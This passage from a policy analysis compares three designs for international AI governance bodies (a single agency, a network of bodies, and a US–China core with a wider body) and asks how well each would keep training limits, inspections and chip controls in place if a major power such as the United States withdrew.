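| Design | Coordination after the exit | Restraint after the exit |
|---|---|---|
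| One agency | Continues with less money and expertise | Inspectors lose access to American sites |
| Network of bodies | Unaffected in any body the United States stays in | The inspection body loses the same access |
| US–China core with a wider body | Continues in the wider body | The core ends, but other states can still restrict chip supplies |

None of the designs would be likely to preserve the limits if a major power left. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The United States would therefore have little reason to hold back alone, and China would have just as little reason to do so while American companies trained without limits.

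A single agency's main advantage is that it can make states lose more by leaving, though this deters moderate temptation better than the chance to win a race. Suppose escaping the limits is worth 10 to a state, while access to safety research, recognized tests and a vote on standards is worth 12. If one agency provides everything, the state does better to stay. In a network, it could leave the inspection body and keep the other benefits. But if the chance to win a race made escaping the limits worth 50, the state would leave the single agency anyway, and the coordination work would lose a major member that a network might have kept.

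The best argument for a network is that much of one already exists. Governments can agree on tests and standards without settling who may train what, and a state that refuses inspections can still contribute to that work. Separate bodies could also monitor a state that has left and collect evidence from whistleblowers. However, a network might never gain a body with the power to inspect. An exit would then do little harm, partly because the network had never restrained its members.

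The proposal by Scher and colleagues combines a two-state core with a wider body. The United States and China, whose restraint matters most, would negotiate directly, and only they would need to agree on changes to the limits. Each would run its own verification programme and receive all the technical body's information unfiltered. After an American exit, China would therefore still have its own analysts and satellites, while the wider membership could keep tracking chips. Governments could also build this design gradually. In the proposal's hypothetical path, joint declarations and secure communication channels come before any limits, and Washington and Beijing have begun to agree on both.

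The weakness of a US–China core is that if the United States left and no other state had joined the council, China would be the council's only member. Because the council can amend the agreement by consensus, China could then rewrite the rules alone, and America's allies would probably leave too. The charter could prevent this by naming other states, such as major chipmaking countries, to join the council as soon as a founding member gave notice.

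Drafters could also combine features of the three designs. They could keep scientific assessment, incident reporting and basic standards outside the body that sets limits, since other states benefit if a state that leaves that body still takes part in them. They could also make access to new chips and shared safety research depend on accepting inspections, so that a state would lose both if it left to race.
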